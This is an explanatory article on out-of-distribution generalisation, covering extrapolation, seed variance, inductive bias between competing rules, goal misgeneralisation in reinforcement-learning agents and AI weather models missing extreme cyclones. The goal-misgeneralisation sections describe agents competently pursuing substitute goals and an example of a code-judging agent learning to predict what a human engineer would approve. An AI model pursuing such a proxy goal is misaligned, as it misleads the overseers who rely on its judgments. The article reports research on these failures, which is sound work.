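When two inputs always agree in the training data, a network can also attribute part of an effect to each. Gradient descent may produce this split even when the inputs agree only most of the time. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that a linear classifier can put weight on a feature that usually accompanies the label, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly.

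### An input that barely varied

Programmers often rescale inputs before training so that they have similar sizes. The usual method subtracts the training average and divides by the training standard deviation. Suppose a sensor reading was constant during training apart from jitter with a standard deviation of 0.001. If the reading later changes by 1, the model's input changes by 1,000.

Because the rescaled jitter varies, its weight receives a gradient. If the jitter is unrelated to the outcome, training will usually bring the weight close to zero, but the remaining error may still matter. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the estimated weight will typically be off by about 0.01. Multiplied by 1,000, this error shifts the output by 10.

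An exactly constant input has a standard deviation of zero, so many programs divide by a tiny number instead. According to comments in OpenTau's robot-learning code, a supposedly constant input could then reach about 10⁸ when it deviates. The code therefore replaces any standard deviation below 10⁻⁸ with 1, so that a deviation of 1 stays 1. This protects against exact constants but not the sensor with a jitter of 0.001, which is well above the threshold.

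### How deep networks continue beyond their data

A linear model extrapolates in a straight line indefinitely. A deep network's extrapolation depends largely on its activation function, the fixed curve that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The ReLU function returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces joined together, so along any fixed direction it eventually continues in a straight line.

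Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that a ReLU network's predictions usually start to follow a straight line almost as soon as its inputs move outside the training data. They trained networks on quadratic, cosine and other curves, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, and followed each network's predictions outwards in 5,000 random directions. In over 96% of cases, a straight line fitted the predictions almost perfectly (R² above 0.99). A network that has learned part of a quadratic curve therefore departs from the curve near the edge of its training data.

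Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of an omitted factor directly. The true rule was linear, which should suit a ReLU network, but they fixed one input at 0.1 in every training example and then varied it in the test. The errors were much larger than for networks whose training data had covered every direction. They proved that such coverage is sufficient for a very wide two-layer network to learn a linear rule everywhere, given enough examples. Ordinary linear regression needs less coverage. For example, it could recover the rule from data in which every input was positive, whereas the function a ReLU network learns may bend where the inputs turn negative.

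Research since 2025 has added exceptions and other activation functions:

- Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, used the same theory of very wide ReLU networks and found quadratic rather than linear behaviour for new points close to the origin.
- *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which are S-shaped curves, approach a constant exponentially fast as an input grows. A new factor can still change their output, but the change levels off.
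- *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU neuron grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, so one might expect the whole network to do the same. In the measurements it diverged on both sides.

The choice of inputs also matters. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the example of the wave sin(x) between −π and π. The degree-nine Taylor polynomial differs from the wave by less than 0.01 in that range, so the two would be hard to distinguish using slightly noisy data. At x = 2π, however, the wave is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. A designer who supplies sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x has already assumed that the pattern repeats, and even a linear model can then continue the wave correctly.

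New combinations of familiar inputs can also cause errors. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) describes a trained network's prediction as a sum of corrections from the training examples. An example strongly affects the prediction for a new input only if the two produce similar gradients. When a network was trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 4, those digits formed separate clusters by gradient similarity, while the digits 5 to 9 remained mixed together. Every pixel that makes up a 7 may have varied in training, but the network had no examples of the whole pattern.

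### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks trained with different seeds can give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere, because leftover weights depend on their starting values. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but may behave differently under new conditions.

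Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings, the standard deviation was only about twice as large as on the ordinary test.

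In a medical example that is closer to an omitted factor, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' scores differed more on these images than on the ordinary test set. For two of the models, predicted risk was related to actual disease in nearly the same way on every familiar camera, but in clearly different ways on the new one.

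Most of the failure was common to all the copies, regardless of seed. Pixelation reduced their average score from 75.9% to 19.7%, a loss of 56 points, while the copies differed from one another by a few points. Agreement between two copies would therefore be weak evidence that either is right.

Later studies have found both large and small effects of the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models and found that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

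Training many copies of a network and keeping the best may not solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested this approach for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter the model's answer. For handwritten digits, the copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second. But for a data set about frost on Mars, the correlation between the two test sets was as low as 31%, so a copy that did well on one could easily be ordinary on the other.

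By contrast, language models in *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) gave fairly stable results on tests of grammar. Across 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations, the average gap between the best and worst of three seeds was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.020. The gaps tended to be larger for phenomena on which the models were less accurate overall.

### When is the change sharp, gradual or absent?

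For the linear model, the size of the change follows from one formula:

change in output = w × (change in z) / s,

where s is the number by which the software divided the input. A sharp change needs a sizeable w, a large movement in z or a very small s. If z itself drifts slowly, the output drifts with it. There is no change if the model receives no input that carries a trace of the factor, or if training has brought w to zero. Further training can also remove a response that a model already had, as when a language model stops reading a flag that never changed. Decision trees ignore an input that was constant in training for a simpler reason: they work by splitting the examples into groups, and a constant input offers nowhere to split.

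A ReLU network can also show no response to z until z passes a threshold. Suppose a neuron has a leftover weight of 0.8 on z, and its other inputs and intercept add up to −4. Its output is max(0, 0.8z − 4), which stays at 0 until z reaches 5 and then rises by 0.8 per unit. An engineer who tested the network at z = 3 would see no response and might wrongly conclude that the factor was safe to ignore.

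Classifiers can turn a gradual change into a sudden one because they output whichever class has the highest score. If one class leads by 0.3 and each unit of z reduces the lead by 0.1, the label stays the same until z reaches 3 and then flips. Someone who monitors only the labels gets no warning, because the shrinking lead is visible only in the scores.

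## Which rule does a network learn when training never separates two of them?

Sometimes a gap in the training data leaves two sensible rules that both fit the data and that a person can write down in advance. Experimenters can create such a case by choosing two rules, training a network only on examples where they agree, and then testing it where they differ. Because both rules fit the training data equally well, the test reveals the network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over the other.

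### Two tables that mostly agree

To add two numbers from 0 to 3 modulo 4, add them as usual and subtract 4 if the total is 4 or more, so 3 + 2 gives 1. Bitwise XOR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. In binary, 3 is 11 and 2 is 10, so XOR gives 01, which is also 1. Where a cell in the table has two numbers, the first is the result of addition and the second is the result of XOR.

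| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

The two operations agree on 12 of the 16 entries and differ only when both numbers are odd. In binary, adding two odd numbers carries a 1 from the last column into the next, whereas XOR never carries. This carry is always 0 in the 12 shared entries, so it corresponds to the omitted factor. A learner who saw only those entries couldn't tell which operation had produced them.

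Researchers ran this experiment with larger tables. Each table belonged to a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third and obeys a few rules, such as that every element has an inverse. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. A5 consists of the 60 rearrangements in S5 that an even number of swaps can produce. A5×Z2 pairs each of those 60 with a switch that is off or on, so it also has 120 elements.

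The elements of S5 can be written in the same form, with the switch recording an extra swap of two particular objects. If the first element's switch is off, the two groups give the same product. If it is on, multiplication in S5 exchanges the names of those two objects in the second rearrangement before combining, while multiplication in A5×Z2 does not. The exchange leaves 6 of the 60 rearrangements unchanged. The tables therefore agree on every product where the first switch is off and a tenth of those where it is on, or 55% of all 14,400 products.

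The team trained 100 small networks on all the products that S5 and A5×Z2 share, varying only the starting weights. About 4% of the networks also got the rest of the S5 table right, about 6% got the rest of the A5×Z2 table right, and about 90% learned neither. With so few successes, the difference between 4% and 6% is no evidence that networks are more likely to learn one table than the other.

The 90% did not fail because the task was too hard or the examples too few. Earlier researchers had found that such a network can learn a group's whole table from a random 40% of it. Networks that saw only a random 60% of the shared products also got all the other shared products right. So a random 40% of the table was more useful than a 55% that left out one kind of product.

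A larger experiment did find that networks learned one rule more often. It used S4 and A4×Z2, the corresponding groups for four objects, which have 24 elements each. Of 10,000 networks trained on the products the two groups share, 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4×Z2 and 93% learned neither. S4 was 13 times as common as A4×Z2, but about 50 networks learned A4×Z2 from the same data with the same settings.

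Results for other pairs of groups varied. For two groups with 96 elements each, which agreed on 75% of their products, the networks learned only the one in which the order of the elements makes no difference. For two groups with 100 elements each, which agreed on 51% of their products, no network learned either. The team suspected this was because some answers were more common than others in the shared part of the multiplication table.

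### Does the simpler rule win?

One might expect a network to learn the simpler of two rules, but testing this requires a measure of simplicity. For each of the 10,000 trained networks, the team measured the remaining training error, the overall size of the weights, and the local learning coefficient. The coefficient is low when many nearby settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, which is a sign of a simple solution.

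All three measurements tended to be lower in networks that had learned S4. Networks that had learned A4×Z2 tended to have a higher coefficient and training error than those that had learned S4, but both were usually lower than in networks that had learned neither. This fits the idea that simpler solutions are more common.

The coefficient has several weaknesses as a predictor of what a network will do. Many networks with a low coefficient had learned neither group, possibly because they had found a third simple rule. The coefficient was also highly correlated with the training error, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them matters. Both are measured after training. Predicting beforehand which group a network will learn would require a measure of the groups themselves, and the team found none that was always right.

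They also looked at when the outcome becomes fixed. Their training procedure used no random numbers after the start, so the starting weights strictly determined everything. But when they made small random changes to the weights during training and then continued, early changes could alter which group a network learned. After a certain point the changes no longer had this effect, even though testing the network on unseen products would not yet have shown which group it would learn.

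A network can also lose a rule that it has learned. The team trained networks on random products from S5 until they had learned the whole table, and then continued with only the products that S5 shares with A5×Z2. These products were consistent with S5 but did not reinforce the rest of its table. About 7% of the networks partly lost the rest of the table while remaining perfect on the shared part, and a few of these later recovered it.

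### Two rules for English questions

Linguists have argued about this kind of choice since the 1960s. To turn "the newt does sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. At least two rules describe this step. MOVE-MAIN moves the main verb's auxiliary, and MOVE-FIRST moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

The two rules produce different questions when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary, as in "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". MOVE-MAIN correctly gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while MOVE-FIRST gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Noam Chomsky argued that people must have an inborn preference for rules based on grammatical structure, because all children learn MOVE-MAIN even though they rarely hear sentences that separate the two rules. Other linguists dispute how rare such sentences are.

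McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested which rule neural networks learn. Each training sentence ended with an instruction to copy it or turn it into a question. Sentences like the one about the zebras came only with the instruction to copy. The training data therefore included clauses of this kind and questions, but no questions formed from sentences with such clauses, just as the fleet's records in the braking example included ice and summer tyres but no car with summer tyres on ice.

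The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. The GRU and LSTM designs have gates that control what the summary keeps, which a simple recurrent network (SRN) lacks. Some versions also had attention, which lets the network look back at individual words as it writes, choosing them by either position or content. The table gives the share of test questions that began with the verb that MOVE-MAIN requires. Each figure is the median of 100 runs.

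| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Most of the networks favoured MOVE-FIRST, but a change with no obvious connection to grammar could reverse the result. SRNs used MOVE-MAIN more with attention by content than with attention by position, while GRUs used it much less. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs to the fact that a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has a memory without such a limit. This makes it easier for the LSTM to count words, and so perhaps to learn a rule about position. Adding a limit to the LSTM raised its use of MOVE-MAIN from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered its use from 78% to 54%.

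The random seed mattered as well. Among SRNs with attention by content, individual runs ranged from 17% to 90%.

A more direct way to favour MOVE-MAIN was to build grammar into the network. When the network's connections followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, the figure was 99%, compared with 5% for the same design with incorrect trees. Marking the correct structure with brackets in the text of an ordinary GRU gave only 35%. When the training data did separate the rules, the ordinary GRU and the tree network could both learn either one, so the original results reflect a preference rather than an inability to learn the other rule.

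In a second task, the networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, after training in which the subject and the nearest noun were always both singular or both plural. The tree network's median score for the correct rule was 94%, but all the networks without trees made the verb agree with the nearest noun and had median scores of 5% or lower. The GRU that learned MOVE-MAIN for questions therefore had no general preference for grammatical structure.

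### Later work on unstable runs

Research then moved to transformers. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), early studies found that transformers preferred rules based on word order, but in 2023 Murty and colleagues saw them switch to the grammatical rule if training continued long after ordinary test scores had stopped improving.

Qin and colleagues found that the copying examples largely determine which rule the networks learn. They kept the training questions the same and changed only the sentences to be copied, with 50 seeds for each version. No run learned MOVE-MAIN when none of the copied sentences had a clause between subject and verb, but the runs strongly favoured it when all of them did. Copying doesn't involve moving verbs, so the rule that the networks learned for forming questions depended on data from a different task.

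Mixtures of the two kinds of sentence gave less predictable results. Every run was perfect on the ordinary test, but in some runs the accuracy on sentences that separate the rules rose and fell throughout training. The runs that settled ended at either 100% or 0% on those sentences. When 10% of the copied sentences were of the kind that favours MOVE-FIRST, some seeds settled on one rule and some on the other, so an average accuracy of 50% over such runs would not describe any of the settled ones.

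The results also depended on how many different structures the copied sentences had. With fewer than five, the networks memorised the sentences and did not learn a general rule. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the runs reliably settled on a rule. In the group-table experiments, too, networks that learned one of the groups stopped changing their answers, while many that learned neither kept changing their answers to unseen products late in training.

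DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, repeated the question task with transformers and measured the probability of each possible output. An ordinary transformer was more likely to begin with the verb that MOVE-MAIN requires, but more likely to produce a complete question that followed MOVE-FIRST. The rule it seemed to have learned therefore depended on whether one checked only the first word or the whole question.

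They also gave the transformer a stack, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. This suits grammar because a reader has to finish an inner clause before returning to the outer one. The best version with a single stack produced the complete MOVE-MAIN question with an average probability of 32%, while earlier networks had typically scored 0%. On the tense task, even this version tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun. DuSell and Cotterell note that how simple a rule is always depends on how the learner represents rules. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar argument about languages of description.

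In an even smaller test, a network has to sort strings of brackets into two classes, and its training data contain only strings on which two rules agree. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other accepts it only if the brackets are also properly nested. The rules disagree on "())(", which has two of each bracket but is not properly nested. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers on this task and found that they had learned several distinct rules.

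A network's attention patterns partly predicted which rule it had learned. If its attention followed the nesting of the brackets on familiar strings, it was likely to apply the nesting rule to new ones. This was true even when removing those attention patterns showed that the rule didn't depend on them.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* also tested counting against nesting and found that LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule, while the rule transformers learned varied with the seed and the settings. In the question task, however, LSTMs almost always learned the rule based on word order. The same type of network can therefore favour structure in one task and word order in another, so the type alone is not enough to predict the rule.

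### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Here the two rules are goals that lead to the same actions in training.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent therefore earned the same reward whether it followed the rule "get the coin" or "go to the right". When the researchers placed the coin at random positions, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the monsters.

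An agent that runs through the whole level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed.

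The agent might have learned to go to the end wall rather than to go to the right. To distinguish these two goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on through it every time.

The agent also had a second part, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference to it. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Nobody could have seen this from the training scores. Some researchers now train groups of models to disagree on such tasks in order to reveal the rival goals.

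### Wrong goals and lost skills

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. This differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain the term.

Shah and colleagues showed both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. In training, a partner that knew the order often led the way, and the agent learned to follow. When the partner led, following it and visiting the spheres in the right order meant taking the same path.

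In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent moved skilfully around the obstacles as it followed this partner, and it repeatedly lost points. It did worse than an agent moving at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent also received its past rewards as an input, so it had evidence that something was wrong. But in training, a good partner had never led it into a series of penalties, so it had no chance to learn how to respond to one.

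When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. This loss of skill did less damage than following the bad partner, because an agent that stands still collects no penalties. The main reason to treat the two failures separately is that a more competent agent can do more harm when it pursues a wrong goal.

The difference between pursuing the wrong goal and losing skill is harder to define exactly. Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions. If a goal explains the path better but the reward is low, they call the failure goal misgeneralisation. They could calculate this in a small grid world, where an agent that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while an agent that had lost its skill had a probability of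 about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little further tuning would make it perform well. By their definition, an agent has a goal if its behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, whether or not the agent contains any representation of that goal.

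Another of their examples resembles the dry roads. An agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. In one version, each training game lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In a 200-step game, a trained agent often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on 25-step games then kept collecting shields when it should have switched to apples. The omitted factor was the absence of monsters. Agents trained on 100-step games had played with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

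*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent with the wrong one. In its example, an agent trained to judge whether computer code is correct may instead learn to predict what a human engineer would say, even if every training label is right. The two goals lead to different answers on code that fools the engineer. The proof does not establish how often training produces the wrong goal.

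### How many examples does it take to separate two goals?

Langosco and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find it anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept heading for the corner rather than the cheese until the region was quite large.

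In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues measured how many separating levels were necessary in three maze games. In two of them, a mouse had to find cheese, which usually lay in a corner in one game and on a dish in the other. In the third, the mouse earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and could learn to collect keys for their own sake. With ordinary training, separating levels had to make up about 1% of the total in the dish game and about 10% in the other two, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

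They also proved that rare examples may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the levels separates the two goals. An agent with the wrong goal can lose at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of the levels separate the goals, for example, it loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, then training can stop with an agent that has the wrong goal. Like the lemma about ambiguous environments, this theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Which goal the agent learns still depends on its inductive bias.

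### Colour, shape and earlier goals

Many researchers expect agents to learn whichever goal is easier. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may rely on simpler features than the intended one, or may give the agent something to aim at more often, as keys do when only chests bring rewards. The appeal to simplicity makes sense for a goal like "go to the right", but it is less helpful when neither goal is obviously simpler.

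One agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so its training never separated colour from shape. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze had learned to detect the goal through one of the image's colour channels. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change the preference.

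Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing the agents' choices more than colour. They trained agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, and then gave them a choice between two objects in each of 276 test environments. Together, these results are evidence against any fixed order of preference between shape and colour.

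The choices were nevertheless consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices and used the scores to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often for about 90% of the pairs, compared with half by guessing. Nothing in training required this consistency, since each agent had learned to reach only one or two kinds of object.

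Some agents were trained on one goal and then on another, and the first goal still influenced their choices afterwards. The proposed explanation is a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4 and the values of the goal's features rise at the same rate. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, red already contributes 2, so training adds only 1 to each feature, leaving red at 3 and ring at 1. An agent trained on the red ring alone would have 2 for each. The earlier training on red therefore leaves ring with a lower value, which matches the experimental results.

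The full model allows for agents learning some features faster than others, and has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents. After fitting these parameters to agents trained on a single goal, Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents trained on two goals in succession. Predicting behaviour from training history goes further than a general appeal to simplicity, but they first had to estimate how much each feature counts from the behaviour of similar agents. All the agents shared one design and one type of maze, and each was trained with a single seed, although the preference between colour and shape had varied with the seed in the earlier maze.

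## What happens when weather and climate models meet conditions left out of their data?

The experiments on coins and grammar used small artificial worlds. Weather forecasting allows a similar test on a real system, because researchers can remove one kind of weather from decades of records and train a model on the rest.

An AI weather model takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts the state a few hours later. Each prediction becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast in six-hour steps requires running the same network 20 times. Many of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made by adjusting a physics-based model to fit observations.

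In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A storm's current strength is a causal factor because it affects how the storm develops over the next few hours. Without the strongest storms, the training data cover only part of that factor's range.

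### Training without strong cyclones

Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and a pressure below 970 hPa to Category 5.

The team trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA, on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015. Each training sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so removing a cyclone also removes the rest of the world's weather at that moment. They therefore included a control in which they removed the same number of snapshots, but none with a strong cyclone.

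| Snapshots removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, none with a strong cyclone | About the same |
| All with a Category 3–5 cyclone, also a quarter | Much too weak |
| Those with a strong cyclone in the Western Pacific | In that ocean, between the full version and the one with no strong cyclones |
| Those with a strong cyclone in the North Atlantic | In that ocean, likewise in between |

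For each version, they trained five networks with different starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different initial conditions.

One of these storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. In ERA5, its pressure fell to about 960 hPa. When the model was trained on the full data or after the random removal, it predicted the drop about a day late, but almost all of the 255 forecasts went below 970 hPa. When it was trained without strong cyclones, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening very slowly, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster would have expected a moderate storm and seen no sign of an error in the output.

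The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the network trained without strong cyclones had some success for the first day. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near that pressure, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast started a day after the storm crossed 988 hPa, the network predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

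FourCastNet's forecasts moved back towards the pressures in its training data, whereas the predictions of the simple ReLU networks that Xu and colleagues tested continued in a straight line outside theirs. FourCastNet's error is dangerous when a storm is still growing, because the forecast looks like ordinary weather.

### Why average accuracy hid the gap

The network trained without strong cyclones had errors similar to the others' on the usual measures, including global and tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. It also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full data, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

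*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that cyclones cover about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's errors doubled at those points and stayed the same everywhere else, its average error would rise by only 0.5%. The rare levels that separated the maze agents' goals had a similarly small effect on average reward.

Measuring errors only near cyclones helps, but it can still miss how much a model underestimates the strongest winds. Chalumeau and colleagues compared two newer models, GenCast from Google DeepMind and FourCastNet 3 from NVIDIA. GenCast's errors were about 1% lower over the whole globe and up to 5% lower around cyclones. But for roughly the first six days of the forecast, GenCast underestimated the strongest winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did.

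A check against physics would not have exposed the gap either. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling motion and the rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre whether or not the training data had included strong cyclones. The version trained on the full data still forecast the storms much better, so the broken balance is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure. Other models have the same flaw. According to Rice University's *AI weather models show promise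 for hurricane forecasts*, a test of Pangu-Weather and Aurora on roughly 200 storms found good paths but winds that departed from the balance, especially near the centre.

### Strong storms in other places

The networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean did much better in that ocean than the network trained without any strong cyclones. They predicted that every tested storm would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. The Western Pacific was the harder test because it supplied about half of the strong-cyclone snapshots, compared with only 9% from the North Atlantic. Even so, for three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the network trained without that ocean's strong cyclones did about as well as the full version.

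Sun and colleagues found this encouraging and somewhat surprising. The inputs implicitly contain location information, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

All five training sets included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network trained without strong tropical cyclones. The two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses in rising moist air, and its winds strengthen markedly as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, and can have very low pressure with fairly light winds. The network's training data therefore covered pressures as low as 960 hPa, but not in combination with tropical winds.

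A later study of rainfall in Dubai fits this explanation. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted the city's 2024 downpour up to eight days ahead, although it brought roughly twice the regional maximum in their training data. The study attributes this to similar events from elsewhere in the world in the training data, an effect it calls "translocation". The result agrees with the transfer between oceans, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast an event stronger than any comparable one in its training data.

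### Later tests of extreme weather

Several studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether AI models can predict extremes. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking temperatures and winds around the world. The AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, particularly for heat. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that the comparison used different kinds of forecast. Most of the AI models gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict an average of the possible outcomes, while the physics-based forecast simulated one possible course of the weather.

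For example, suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a one in five chance of reaching 42 °C and will otherwise reach 37 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38 °C. A model that always gave this forecast would never predict a record, even if it used the exact probabilities. The braking model without a surface input gave an average of 38 m for the same reason.

This objection does not explain the failure on cyclones. All of Sun and colleagues' networks learned the same way, and those whose training data included strong cyclones could forecast Category 5 storms.

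Wessel and colleagues tested three forecast ensembles on heat records over land in 2022. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Two of the ensembles came from Google's AI models GenCast and FGN, and the third was the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) also tested AI ensembles on extremes, and disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond the historical range.

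These are strong forecasting results, but most of the records were probably not out of distribution in the same sense as in the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues counted a record whenever a temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour, so a record for a January night can be an ordinary temperature in July or in a warmer region nearby.

Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones of Category 1 or above. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble did. But the strongest winds it forecast were too weak on average. The training data may be part of the reason, since ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds. FGN had additional training on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger winds, but the strength of its storms stayed close to ERA5's.

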